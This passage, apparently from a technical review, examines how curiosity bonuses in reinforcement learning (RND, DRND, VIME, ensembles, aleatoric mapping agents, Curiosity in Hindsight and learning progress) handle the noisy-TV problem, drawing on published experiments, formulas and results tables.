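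*Beyond Surprise* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a 3D maze where the agent had to find a red box. The agent carried a television it could watch at any time, and each viewing showed a new image of white noise. The study compared the bonuses at seven steps of an episode: two in front of the television, three facing ordinary walls and two with the box in view. RND gave its largest bonus for watching the television. The RND agent also ended with a lower task return than PPO without a bonus, which scored about 0.85 out of a possible 1.

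This is good evidence of exploitation, since the test shows both an inflated bonus and worse performance on the task. As in Bhaskara and Wang's grid world, RND's deterministic target didn't protect it from noise.

The paper's own method, surprise memory, adds a second stage to a bonus such as RND. It starts from the vector of prediction errors, u, instead of only its length. A short-term memory stores errors from the current episode and combines them into a vector u′ that resembles the current error. A second network, W, then learns to reproduce both vectors, and the bonus is its error in doing so:

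r_bonus = ‖W(q) − q‖, where q = [u′, u]

W learns to reproduce prediction errors that keep recurring, so they stop producing much bonus even if they are large. Le and colleagues hoped W would also learn to copy random errors, which would remove the reward for watching static, but this worked only partly. The agent with surprise memory watched less television than the RND agent, and its return of about 0.9 was slightly better than PPO's. But its bonus was still highest in front of the television. W has only 32 hidden units for an input that can contain about 1,000 numbers, so it probably cannot copy arbitrary noise accurately.

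Surprise memory also helped without a television. In Montezuma's Revenge, it raised RND's score after 50 million frames from 2,475 to 5,187.

### Dancing with skulls

Burda and colleagues observed a behaviour in their RND agents that they called "dancing with skulls". Once an agent had collected all the task rewards it could reliably get in Montezuma's Revenge, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Agents behaved similarly in Pitfall.

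They suggest the habit might arise because dangerous states are hard to reach, and so are rarer than safe ones in the agent's past experience. The predictor would then have been trained less on them and would make larger errors. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, the novelty estimate may not be wrong, because a bonus based on exact visit counts would also be larger for rare states. The behaviour still looks like exploitation of the bonus, since the agent keeps repeating the same dangerous moves instead of looking for new rooms.

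Le and colleagues found that a novelty bonus can also hurt task performance in dangerous environments. In Lava-Crossing, a grid-world task where touching lava kills the agent, PPO averaged a return of 0.78 without a bonus but only 0.25 with RND. They attribute the drop to the unusual views near the lava, which are hard to predict. With surprise memory, the return recovered to 0.71. However, RND's results varied widely between the five runs.

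### Scaling and initialisation

RND can prefer one state to another before the agent has visited either. Suppose the target and predictor are both linear, meaning that each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, and their weights are independent random draws with variance σ². The expected bonus for an input x (per output) is then

2σ²‖x‖²

Doubling every number in the input therefore quadruples the bonus, although the state is no more novel. Real networks are more complicated, but their bonuses also depend on the size of the input and on the random starting weights.

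Burda and colleagues call input scaling "crucial" for RND because the target network is frozen and cannot adapt. Without scaling, the target's outputs may vary too little to carry much information about the input. They subtract a running mean from each input, divide by a running standard deviation and clip the result to between −5 and 5. The initial mean and standard deviation come from a random agent, which sees only a small part of the game. A pixel that barely changed during those steps has a tiny standard deviation, so a slight change later can push its scaled value to the clipping limit until the running statistics adjust.

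RND can give different bonuses to states that have been visited equally often. In *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) trained RND on a small dataset and tracked five of its states, whose bonuses still differed considerably after equal numbers of visits. These differences can send an agent to the wrong places first, but they won't trap it permanently if all the bonuses shrink with further visits.

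### Errors that hide new places

A novelty estimate can also be too low for unfamiliar inputs. In Burda and colleagues' digit experiment, RND's predictor had high error on unfamiliar images, as intended. But in *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained RND on points that formed a ring, and the predictor also copied the target accurately in the empty area inside it. The bonus there was almost as low as on the ring itself, even though the area was far from any training point.

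Their explanation is that the target and predictor usually have the same architecture. The target then varies mostly in ways that the predictor finds easy to learn, and the predictor can guess its output correctly in places it has never seen. They replaced the target with a set of random waves:

fⱼ(x) = √2 cos(ωⱼ · x + bⱼ)

The frequencies ωⱼ and offsets bⱼ are chosen at random and then held fixed. The bandwidth α controls how quickly the waves vary, and a smaller α makes the target harder to guess far from the data.

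This kind of error can make an agent overlook a new area, which slows exploration. The agent earns no extra reward for overlooking it, so the policy has nothing to exploit.

Poor exploration doesn't prove that the novelty estimate is at fault. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella et al., 2026) tested RND with no task reward. RND explored more than an agent without a bonus in a 50-by-50 grid and with a simulated running robot, but failed in a spiral maze. The most important part of the paper's own method there was periodically resetting part of the networks, which helped the policy keep adapting as the frontier of new places moved. RND may therefore have failed in the maze partly because its policy didn't keep adapting.

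A similar question came up in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset and RND penalises unfamiliar actions. *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Nikulin, Kurenkov et al., 2023) found that the method had struggled because the policy could not effectively minimise the penalty. Earlier work had concluded that RND could not distinguish familiar actions from unfamiliar ones well enough. Changing how the network combined states and actions solved the problem.

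### Distributional RND

*Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2024) introduces DRND, a method meant to correct both the uneven bonuses before training and the weak link between bonuses and visit counts afterwards. DRND uses N fixed random target networks instead of one. Each time an observation x appears, the predictor f learns to copy the output of one target picked at random. After n visits to x, the best prediction is the average of the n outputs f was given.

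For a single output number, let μ be the mean over all N targets and B₂ the mean of their squares. An average of n random picks has an expected square of μ² + (B₂ − μ²)/n. Rearranging this gives an estimate of 1/n, and its square root is the second part of the bonus:

b₁ = ‖f(x) − μ(x)‖²

b₂ = √[(f(x)² − μ(x)²) / (B₂(x) − μ(x)²)] ≈ 1/√n

r_bonus = αb₁ + (1 − α)b₂

Here α is a fixed weight, unrelated to the bandwidth above. The first term is more reliable after only a few visits, when the count estimate is still noisy. The first term also shrinks much faster, so the second term dominates later without any change to α.

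Yang and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the bonuses were from the ideal pattern on 100 small random datasets. Before training, when all bonuses should be equal, DRND reduced the divergence from 0.038 to 0.007. After training, when bonuses should follow 1/√n, DRND reduced it from 0.095 to 0.048. But averaging over more targets doesn't remove the effect of input size. In the linear example, the expected first term is (1 + 1/N)σ²‖x‖², so even an unlimited number of targets would only halve it compared with a single target.

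DRND also learned faster than RND and reached higher final scores in Montezuma's Revenge, Gravitar and Venture. In 2025, Fang and colleagues, who include several of DRND's creators, retested DRND against a new variant, RDD. RDD replaces the set of target networks with random draws from a bell curve around a fixed network's output. The table gives average scores in the four Atari games they tested.

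| Game | PPO, no bonus | RND | DRND | RDD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 5,494 | 6,829 | 8,239 |
| Private Eye | 198 | 3,318 | 6,057 | 11,223 |
| Gravitar | 99 | 3,130 | 3,875 | 3,342 |
| Breakout | 79 | 54 | 69 | 109 |

DRND beat RND in all four games, but the baselines in Montezuma's Revenge were weak. In Burda and colleagues' original tests, PPO scored well above zero and RND scored almost as high as RDD does here. Differences in the amount of training and other settings may explain this, so the table is better evidence of how the methods rank within this study than of progress since 2018.

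Jeong and colleagues, a separate group, included DRND in their 2026 tests. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with the wave target kept improving after the RND and DRND agents had levelled off. It was also the only one to reach 80% success in a task where a robot arm pushes an object to a goal.

### Coin-flip counts

Lobel and colleagues estimate visit counts with a coin-flip network. Each time the agent visits a state, the algorithm flips d coins and records the results as a list of +1s and −1s. The network learns to predict this list from the state. Fair coin flips are unpredictable, so the network's best prediction is the average of all the lists recorded for that state.

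The size of this average reveals the number of visits. After one visit, each entry is +1 or −1, and its square is 1. After two visits, the flips agree half the time, giving a square of 1, and cancel half the time, giving 0, so the expected square is 1/2. After n visits it is 1/n. Averaging over the d coins makes the estimate less noisy, and the bonus is

r_bonus = √(‖f(s)‖²/d) ≈ 1/√n

In the basic version, the network's output tends to be close to 0 for a state very different from its training data, so the newest states would earn almost no bonus. Lobel and colleagues therefore add the output of a fixed random network, scaled so that an unseen state starts with a bonus of about 1. They also train more often on states that seem rare. Both changes made the estimates more accurate.

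In the image-based grid world, the coin-flip bonuses were much closer to the true counts than those of RND or PixelCNN. Yet the coin-flip agent did only about as well as RND on the task, which suggests that RND's errors did little harm there. The coin-flip agent beat RND in six of nine robot-arm tasks and in four of five other control tasks. In the standard version of Montezuma's Revenge, it performed about the same as RND and PixelCNN, but it outperformed RND when the researchers increased the probability of sticky actions. In Yang and colleagues' later comparison, DRND outperformed the coin-flip agent.

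Researchers have since applied coin-flip counts to language models. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) uses them to reward unfamiliar pairs of prompts and responses during training. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) uses them to guide a search through possible lines of reasoning.

Sticky actions are a milder test than a television with unlimited random images, because they mostly lead to states the agent can visit again. With the television, the coin-flip network has to learn to cancel the output of its fixed random network on images it has never seen, and DRND has to learn the average of its targets on such images, so both have the same difficulty as RND.

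Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that their wave target doesn't remove the noisy-TV problem either. If two views of the same place differ only in q independent noisy inputs, each with standard deviation σ, the average correlation between the target's outputs is

(1 + 2σ²/α²)^(−q/2)

With 200 noisy pixels and a bandwidth ten times the standard deviation of the noise, the correlation is only about 0.14, so the target's outputs for the two views are largely unrelated. A wider bandwidth would raise the correlation, but it could also hide real differences between places.

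## Do bonuses for reducible uncertainty ignore noise?

A bonus for reducible (epistemic) uncertainty ignores noise if the agent can measure that uncertainty exactly. Agents built on neural networks have to estimate it, and a television with enough variety can keep some of these estimates too high for a long time.

### What fades when an agent flips a coin

Suppose an agent keeps flipping a fair coin without knowing that it is fair. With heads recorded as 1 and tails as 0, the variance of a flip is 0.25, however many flips the agent has seen. The agent is also uncertain about the coin's bias, θ, which is the probability of heads. If it starts with a uniform prior, treating every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the variance of θ is 1/12, or about 0.083. After n flips, half of them heads, the variance is

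Var(θ) = 0.25 / (n + 3)

which comes to 0.010 after 22 flips. A bonus equal to the variance of the flip never fades, but a bonus equal to the variance of θ does.

Surprisal splits similarly into information and noise. Before the first flip, the agent expects an average surprisal of 0.69, of which 0.19 is information about θ and 0.50 is noise. After 22 evenly split flips, it still expects 0.69, but only 0.02 of that is information. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that flips the coin forever can expect a total discounted reward of about 69 if it is rewarded for surprisal, and less than 2 if it is rewarded for information.

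### Information gain

Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, applied this idea to a neural network that predicts the next observation. Their agent keeps a probability distribution over the network's weights, θ, instead of a single value for each weight. When the agent takes action a and sees the next observation x′, it updates the distribution, and the bonus measures how far the distribution moved:

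r_bonus = KL( p(θ | h, a, x′) ‖ p(θ | h) )

Here h is everything the agent had seen before. This bonus, averaged over the possible next observations, is the information the agent expects to gain. An agent watching television static gets a bonus while it is still learning that the pixels are random. After that, another random frame hardly changes the distribution, so the bonus is almost zero.

The updated distribution, called the posterior, can be hard to compute. For the coin, the agent only needs to count heads and tails. For a neural network, Bayes' rule requires an integral over all possible settings of the weights, which is generally too hard to compute. VIME therefore approximates the posterior by giving each weight its own bell curve, with a mean μᵢ and a width σᵢ, and ignoring any relationship between weights. For a network with a million weights, this means storing two million numbers,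 instead of the about 500 billion needed to store how every pair of weights varies together.

VIME estimates the bonus by taking one small step towards the updated distribution. Leaving out the terms for changes in the widths, the result is proportional to

Σᵢ σᵢ² gᵢ²

where gᵢ measures how strongly the new observation pushes on the mean of weight i. Random frames keep producing prediction errors, so gᵢ can stay large in front of a television. The bonus there fades only as training narrows the widths σᵢ, and if the approximation leaves them too wide, the static keeps paying.

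Houthooft and colleagues tested VIME on simulated control tasks that gave a reward only for reaching the goal, such as driving a car out of a valley or making a two-legged "cheetah" run forwards. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their controls almost never succeeded, and a bonus for prediction error also did poorly. Agents using VIME reached the goal in most cases. But the tests had no noisy television, so they are evidence that information gain can drive exploration, but only indirect evidence that it resists noise.

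The networks were also small, with one hidden layer of 32 units or two of 64, and the observations contained at most 33 numbers. The researchers divided each bonus by a median of recent ones, which keeps the typical bonus about the same size even when the agent has little left to learn. At that point, the division magnifies any errors in the estimate along with the real information.

### Ensemble disagreement

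A cheaper way to estimate ignorance is to train several models and see how much they disagree. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, used five forward models f₁, …, f₅, which started from different random weights and trained on different random samples of the agent's experience. The bonus is the variance of their predictions. For k models with an average prediction f̄, it is

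r_bonus = (1/k) Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(x, a) − f̄(x, a)‖²

In unfamiliar places, the models' predictions differ because nothing has made them converge. In a familiar and predictable place, the models all correctly predict what will happen. In front of a television, each model should eventually predict the average picture, so their predictions match even though all are wrong about the next frame.

The coin example shows how quickly this should happen. If each of five models estimates the probability of heads from its own n flips, their average disagreement is 0.2/n. After 22 flips, that is about 0.009, close to the 0.010 from the exact calculation.

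Pathak and colleagues first tried the method on pairs of handwritten digits, some predictable and some random. Disagreement fell almost to zero for both kinds. In the Unity maze with the channel-switching television, the ensemble agent reached the goal more reliably than one rewarded for prediction error. Without the television, the two did about equally well. The ensemble also did better in Atari games with an extreme form of sticky actions, in which the game repeated the previous action half the time instead of carrying out the new one.

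Unlike prediction error, disagreement can be calculated without the next observation, so the agent can work out the bonus for an action before taking it and plan ahead. *Plan2Explore* does this inside a learned world model, which lets the agent imagine sequences of future observations. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020), which introduced the method, treats the disagreement of a set of one-step models as an approximation to expected information gain. Across 20 control tasks, the agent explored from images without any task reward, then used what it had learned to solve tasks given afterwards. Robotics researchers still build on this work. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) cites VIME, disagreement and Plan2Explore as background to a system that uses a world model's curiosity signal to collect images for training a robot's vision.

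The argument that the models will agree about noise assumes that they have enough samples, and the number needed can be large. The coin is an easy case because nothing about the situation changes between flips. With a portable television, the input frame may itself be random static, so each model also has to learn that none of those pixels help predict the next frame.

Suppose several linear models predict each pixel from all 7,056 pixels of an 84-by-84 frame, and each is trained on its own set of random frames. Each model needs roughly 78,000 frames before their disagreement drops to about a tenth of the noise's variance, while ten flips are enough for the coin. Real forward models are not linear and often use fewer features, so the numbers will differ, but an agent could still spend a large part of its training in front of the screen before the bonus fades.

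An ensemble's bonus can also disappear while the agent still knows little about a place, because the models agree too soon. Jarrett and colleagues note that large models are difficult to train as an ensemble and often converge too early to the same outputs. Giving the models different starting weights and different data makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Another drawback of ensembles is their size. *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared an ensemble with ICM and reported that the ensemble had 26.47 million parameters, ten times as many as ICM's single forward model. Dropout, which imitates an ensemble by randomly switching off parts of one network, would need fewer parameters. Pathak and colleagues tried it, but it explored less well than a real ensemble.

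### Subtracting predicted noise

An agent could instead estimate the noise and subtract it from the prediction error. Aleatoric Mapping Agents (AMAs) do this with one network that has two outputs. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, the published version of their 2021 paper, have the network predict the average next observation, μ̂, and a variance σ̂ⱼ² for each number j in the observation. The bonus is

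r_bonus = ‖x′ − μ̂‖² − w Σⱼ σ̂ⱼ²

where w sets how much of the predicted variance to subtract. The network learns both outputs by minimising

Σⱼ (x′ⱼ − μ̂ⱼ)² / σ̂ⱼ² + λ Σⱼ log σ̂ⱼ²

In the first term, a high predicted variance reduces the penalty for a large error. The second term stops the network from predicting a high variance everywhere, and λ controls how expensive that is. If the squared error for one number averages m, the loss is lowest when the predicted variance is m/λ. The average bonus that remains is then

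m(1 − w/λ)

With w = λ = 1 and a perfectly trained network, the average bonus for noise is zero. For a fair coin, the error and the predicted variance are both 0.25, so they cancel.

In the digit test, the network learned to predict high variance over most of the image for the random pairs, and these pairs became no more rewarding than the repeated zeros. In the MiniGrid mazes, the noisy action filled about half of the next observation with random numbers. AMAs explored about as well as prediction-error agents without this noise. Adding it hardly affected the AMAs, unlike the prediction-error agents.

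The result depends on w and λ. The table shows how changing them affects new states visited in MiniGrid and the greatest distance covered in Super Mario Bros. The fourth column is the fraction of the noise's error that the formula above leaves as a bonus.

| Environment | w | λ | 1 − w/λ | Without television | With television |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mario | 2 | 0.1 | −19 | 598 | 641 |
| Mario | 2 | 1 | −1 | 616 | 715 |
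| Mario | 1 | 1 | 0 | 725 | 814 |
| Mario | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 568 | 516 |
| Mario | 2 | 10 | 0.8 | 1,092 | 451 |
| MiniGrid | 2 | 0.1 | −19 | 115 | 107 |
| MiniGrid | 1 | 0.1 | −9 | 100 | 92 |
| MiniGrid | 0.5 | 0.1 | −4 | 100 | 70 |
| MiniGrid | 1 | 1 | 0 | 85 | 5 |
| MiniGrid | 1 | 10 | 0.9 | 44 | 3 |

The formula predicts most of the pattern. Wherever it leaves a positive bonus on noise, the agent did worse with the television, and in Mario the agents with no bonus on noise did slightly better with the television. The clear exception is MiniGrid with w = λ = 1, where noise should have earned no bonus but the agent visited only 5 new states. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that MiniGrid's sparse observations made the network less likely to predict a high variance. They therefore used λ = 0.1 in their main tests and limited the bonus to between 0 and 1, so that overestimates of the noise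 could not make it negative. A designer who doesn't know in advance what the noise looks like would have trouble choosing these settings.

The method can also subtract too much, because the loss doesn't distinguish noise from ignorance, and the variance output learns to match whatever error remains. If an agent enters a complicated but completely predictable room, and the network learns that its errors there are large before it learns to predict the room, the predicted variance cancels the bonus and the agent has no reason to stay. When w is greater than λ and the bonus has no lower limit, the agent is penalised for being there. The method works best when the predicted variance rises slowly in places where the network can still improve.

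Predicted variances are also unreliable far from the training data, as Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge, so the bonus may be least reliable in the places that are newest to the agent. They suggest that some randomness in the agent's choice of actions compensates for this in practice.

### Televisions that trap ensembles and RND

The 2022 paper also compared AMAs with methods that researchers had usually considered safe from noise caused by the agent's own actions. In MiniGrid, RND explored well without the television but poorly with it. The ensemble outperformed an agent without a bonus both with and without the television.

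The ensemble failed in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, where the agents trained on the bonus alone. Mavor-Parker and colleagues added an action that replaced the next frame with tiled copies of a random CIFAR-10 photograph. This action trapped the agents using the ensemble, RND and ICM, and the AMA performed better than all three. When the researchers replaced the photographs with fully random pixels in Mario, the ensemble did considerably worse still. They suggest that an ensemble or RND stops estimating epistemic uncertainty well when a trap contains many new states. That fits the earlier calculation, since a MiniGrid observation contains far fewer random numbers than a full screen of static.

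These tests don't show that AMAs are the best choice in general. Without a television, RND and ICM beat the AMA in the two games, partly because the AMA predicted raw pixels while the others used more compact features. The results with a television are still a useful correction to the 2019 experiments, in which an agent using an ensemble got past a television in a maze. That maze also had a task reward, and its television was a small part of what the agent saw.

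Mavor-Parker and colleagues also studied the natural randomness in Bank Heist, where an ICM agent kept entering and leaving the maze and dropping bombs. When they subtracted predicted variance from ICM's prediction error, the agent stopped doing this. A second AMA, which used pixels, found that the police left it alone if it didn't rob any banks, so it could drive around the maze for very long episodes. It explored well or extremely well in four of its five runs, but stopped exploring in the fifth.

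### Separating noise from novelty in hindsight

Curiosity in Hindsight rewards an agent only for outcomes it still can't explain after learning how the chance events turned out. Jarrett and colleagues illustrate this with a bet on a die. Someone who bets on a 6 and loses could not have predicted the result, but once they know the die showed another number, the loss follows from the rules of the game.

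The method has three parts:

1. After each step, a generator network looks at the observation x, the action a and the next observation x′. It outputs a list of numbers, z, that should describe what chance contributed.
2. A second network, f, reconstructs x′ from x, a and z.
3. A critic network estimates how much z depends on x and a.

The bonus combines the reconstruction error with a penalty for that dependence:

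r_bonus = (1/c) ‖x′ − f(x, a, z)‖² + log[ p(z | x, a) / p(z) ]

where c sets the balance between the two. The generator, the reconstruction network and the critic train alongside the policy, which tries to maximise the bonus.

Without the second term, the generator could copy x′ into z. Reconstruction would then be perfect everywhere, including in places the agent had never visited, and the bonus would vanish. The second term heavily penalizes such a copy because the next observation usually depends on where the agent is and what it does, so z would too. To reduce both terms, z has to contain the unpredictable part of the outcome and leave out the part that f could learn to predict.

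Noise that appears only when the agent presses a button can also be made to fit this rule, even though the picture on the television depends on the action. The researchers treat the environment as if it drew a random picture at every step and displayed it only after a button press. The draw is then independent of the action, and f can learn when the picture appears on the screen. Any random environment can be rewritten in this way.

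Jarrett and colleagues proved that if c is small enough, the bonus is at least as large as the divergence between the true environment and the agent's model, so the bonus is positive wherever the model still has something to learn. They also proved that if the networks can represent the environment and reach their best possible settings, the bonus falls to zero for everything the agent visits. An ordinary surprisal bonus has only the first property.

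The second result applies to perfectly trained networks. In practice, the critic estimates dependence from how well it can distinguish a step's real z from those of other steps in a batch of K, so its estimate for any step cannot exceed log K. Larger leaks of predictable information into z would be only partly penalized.

Even so, the method did well in tests. The researchers added it to BYOL-Explore, the forward-model agent that had stopped making progress in Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions, and called the result BYOL-Hindsight. They first compared the two in the small maze with four moving blocks, using the bonus alone and three runs per method. BYOL-Hindsight got past all four blocks when they moved at random, when random pixels covered a quarter of the frames, and when the agent could switch on random pixels by standing still. In the last case, BYOL-Explore stood still endlessly.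 RND handled the randomly moving blocks but explored much less when it could switch on the pixels.

In Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions, BYOL-Hindsight explored most of the rooms, with or without the task reward. Without sticky actions it did as well as BYOL-Explore, which suggests that the extra networks do little to hinder exploration when there is no noise to remove. It also scored far higher than BYOL-Explore in Bank Heist. It improved on BYOL-Explore in most of the ten Atari games where exploration is hardest, although the researchers ran each game only once.

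### The ideal knowledge-seeking agent

All four methods approximate an ideal that theorists can define exactly. *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) describes an agent whose only goal is to learn as much as possible about its environment. The agent considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, including random ones, and gives more initial weight to those with shorter programs. It then updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

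Let w(ν | h) be the weight of environment ν after history h, and let ξ be the agent's overall prediction, which averages the predictions of all the environments by weight. The value of a policy is

V = Σ_ν w(ν | h) · KL(ν ‖ ξ)

with the divergence taken over everything that the agent would observe until the end of its planning period. The agent chooses the policy with the highest value. This policy leads it to observations about which the remaining candidate environments make different predictions.

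In a simple case, an agent gives equal weight to two candidates, a fair coin and a coin with two heads. The first flip gives about 0.22 nats of information on average. Once a tail comes up, the agent knows that the coin is fair. Its overall prediction then matches that of the only remaining candidate, and further flips give no more information. An agent that seeks entropy would still find the coin more attractive after the tail, because the entropy is 0.56 nats for the first flip and 0.69 nats for every flip after the tail.

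Orseau had proposed such an entropy-seeking agent in 2011, but it worked only in deterministic environments, where every unpredictable observation rules out some candidates. In an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group, he explained that the agent could treat noise as information and stare at a detuned television for ever (MIRI's *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013)). The new agent was meant to correct this.

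Orseau and colleagues proved that their knowledge-seeking agent does not count noise as information, even when the environment is random. They also showed that it learns the true environment well enough to predict the results of actions it doesn't take. An ordinary Bayesian agent that pursues reward has no such guarantee, since it may never try the actions that would correct its mistakes. The knowledge-seeking agent also avoids inescapable traps, where it would presumably have little left to learn.

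*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) reports that the value of the information-seeking agent's policy converges to the best possible value in every computable deterministic environment. Entropy-seeking agents share that property, so it doesn't distinguish the two. The advantage of seeking information appears when the environment is noisy.

Theorists have also designed an agent, BayesExp, that combines knowledge-seeking with a task reward without adding the two together. If the information it could gain by exploring exceeds a threshold, it explores for a fixed period. Otherwise, it takes one step towards the task reward. The threshold shrinks over time, and exploration takes up a decreasing share of the agent's steps. If the discounting meets certain conditions, the agent's task performance, averaged over time, approaches the best possible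 in any computable environment, including random ones.

None of these agents can run exactly on a real computer, because the initial weights over all programs are not computable. Leike and Hutter proved that near-optimal knowledge-seeking policies with a finite planning period are "limit computable", meaning a program can keep revising its answer and will eventually settle on the right one, but nobody can tell in general when it has.

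## Does rewarding learning progress solve the noise problem?

Rewarding learning progress stops an agent from earning a bonus indefinitely by watching noise, because its model cannot keep getting better at predicting noise. But the agent has to measure its progress, and a poor measure can make noise rewarding again or reward useless progress.

### Paying for improvement

Learning progress is the fall in a model's prediction error as it learns. The simplest bonus is

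r_bonus = error before the update − error after the update

Suppose the error in a new room falls from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 over successive visits. The agent receives a reward equal to each drop, so it gets 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125. The total can never exceed the initial error of 1, however long the agent stays. In front of a television that shows fair coin tosses, the squared error stays at 0.25, so the agent gets no reward. In the earlier example, where the bonus equaled the error, the same television gave more reward than all ten rooms.

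The television does give the agent a little reward at first. A model that always predicts heads has an average squared error of 0.5, and learning to predict 0.5 instead lowers the error to 0.25. The agent earns a total of 0.25 for this improvement and can't earn it again.

The total is limited because the error after one update is also the error before the next, so all but the first and last errors cancel. This works only if the agent measures its error on the same test each time. *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* (Kim, Sano and colleagues, 2020) shows that rewarding progress on a fixed test is essentially the same as rewarding a low error on it, which is what someone building a world model wants. But an agent in an unknown environment doesn't have such a test, since nobody knows in advance what it will encounter, and repeating a broad test at every step would take too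 much computation. Practical methods therefore measure progress on the agent's own experience, often only on the latest observation, and this shortcut causes most of their weaknesses.

### Compression progress and Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity

Schmidhuber, who had proposed rewarding improvement in 1991, later restated the idea in terms of data compression. In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007), he describes an agent that stores everything it observes and keeps looking for shorter ways to encode it. The bonus is the number of bits that an improved compressor saves on the same history:

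r_bonus = C(old compressor, history) − C(new compressor, history)

Here C is the number of bits needed to encode the history. Suppose an agent records a lamp's state for 1,000 steps, using one bit per step. If it notices that the lamp changes every seventh step, it might need only 50 bits, and its reward for the discovery is 950. A record of 1,000 coin tosses takes about 1,000 bits with any compressor, so the agent gets almost no reward for it. It also gets no reward for a pattern it already knows. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), Schmidhuber uses this rate of improvement to explain what people find interesting in science, art, music and jokes.

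Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner applied learning progress to robots in 2007, in a method called Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity. *Curiosity and Metacognition* (2026), a review, explains that the reward is proportional to the decrease in prediction error, and that the robot usually chooses the activity with the highest estimated progress but sometimes tries another. These occasional choices are necessary because the robot can't estimate its progress on an activity until it has measured its error there at least twice.

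The method also divides the robot's experience into regions of similar situations and compares errors only within a region. Without this step, if the robot turned from static to a blank wall, its error would drop from 0.25 to 0, and the method would count the drop as progress even though the robot had learned nothing.

Researchers still don't agree on a single formula for learning progress. The general idea leaves open, for example, how far back the agent should look when it compares its present error with a past one. According to *The Curious U* (2025), a review of theories of curiosity, learning progress began as a practical shortcut for artificial agents, and researchers only later showed that it is optimal under specific assumptions.

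### How far back to compare

Kim and colleagues compare a new model with an older one on the same experience:

r_bonus = L(θ_old) − L(θ_new)

L is the prediction error, and θ is each model's weights. In an earlier approach, δ-Progress, the old model is a copy from δ updates ago. If δ is small, the two models are almost identical, and the agent gives up on anything it learns slowly. If δ is large, the agent keeps getting rewarded for old improvements. Suppose an error starts at 1, halves over 1,000 updates, and then stops falling. With δ = 1, the reward never exceeds 0.0007. With δ = 1,000, the reward reaches 0.5, but the agent keeps receiving some reward for almost 1,000 updates after the learning has ended.

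A long comparison also takes a lot of memory, because the agent has to store every model in between. Kim and colleagues found δ-Progress impractical with more than three stored models. Their own method, γ-Progress, keeps a single old model and moves it slightly towards the new one after each update:

θ_old ← γθ_old + (1 − γ)θ_new

Kim and colleagues set this γ to 0.9995, so the old model is a running average that reaches back about 2,000 updates. This γ is separate from the discount factor.

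They tested the method in a simulated room, with an agent that stood in the centre and could only turn to look around. Each quarter of the room contained its own set of spheres. In the mixed room, the spheres in one quarter stayed still, those in another moved back and forth, those in the third moved at random, and those in the fourth were "animate". The animate spheres chased each other, reached for objects, imitated each other or played peekaboo. Each of these four behaviours had a predictable version and a partly random one, making eight in all. In the noisy room, the spheres in three quarters moved at random and only those in the fourth were animate.

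The table shows how good the final world model was compared with one trained by an agent that turned at random, which scores 1. The last two columns count the animate behaviours, out of eight, for which the agent fixated on noise or showed no clear preference.

| Bonus | Mixed room | Noisy room | Fixated on noise | No preference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| γ-Progress | 7.83 | 13.79 | 0 | 0 |
| δ-Progress (δ = 1) | 2.20 | 2.46 | 0 | 7 |
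| RND | 1.25 | 0.85 | 4 | 2 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.62 | 0.76 | 7 | 0 |
| Prediction error | 0.62 | 0.59 | 8 | 0 |

Neither progress bonus made the agent fixate on noise, but δ-Progress usually gave it little reason to look anywhere in particular. A bonus therefore has to reward useful learning strongly enough to guide the agent, as well as avoid attracting it to noise.

The size of γ-Progress's advantage is less certain. Kim and colleagues report the best five of ten runs, and the scores varied a lot between behaviours. The ensemble had only three models, which may have hurt its performance. The agent also received the exact positions of the spheres in view instead of working them out from images, so the experiment doesn't show that γ-Progress can handle a screen full of random pixels.

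### Learning Progress Monitoring

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, ICLR 2026) introduces Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), a method for images. LPM trains a second network to predict how large an old model's error would have been, instead of keeping the old model itself.

1. A dynamics model f predicts the next observation from the current observation o and the action a. The agent records the logarithm of the mean squared error, ε.
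2. A queue of fixed length stores the most recent observations and actions along with their errors.
3. Every N steps, f trains on the agent's past experience. At the same time, an error model g trains on the queue, so that it learns to predict the errors f made before this update.
4. At each step, the agent receives the difference between the error that g predicts and the error that the updated f makes:

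r_bonus = g(o, a) − ε

The agent receives no bonus until the queue is full. After that, if f has improved, its error is smaller than g predicts and the bonus is positive. On static, g soon learns the usual size of f's error. The bonus still varies because some frames are easier to predict than others, but it averages about zero.

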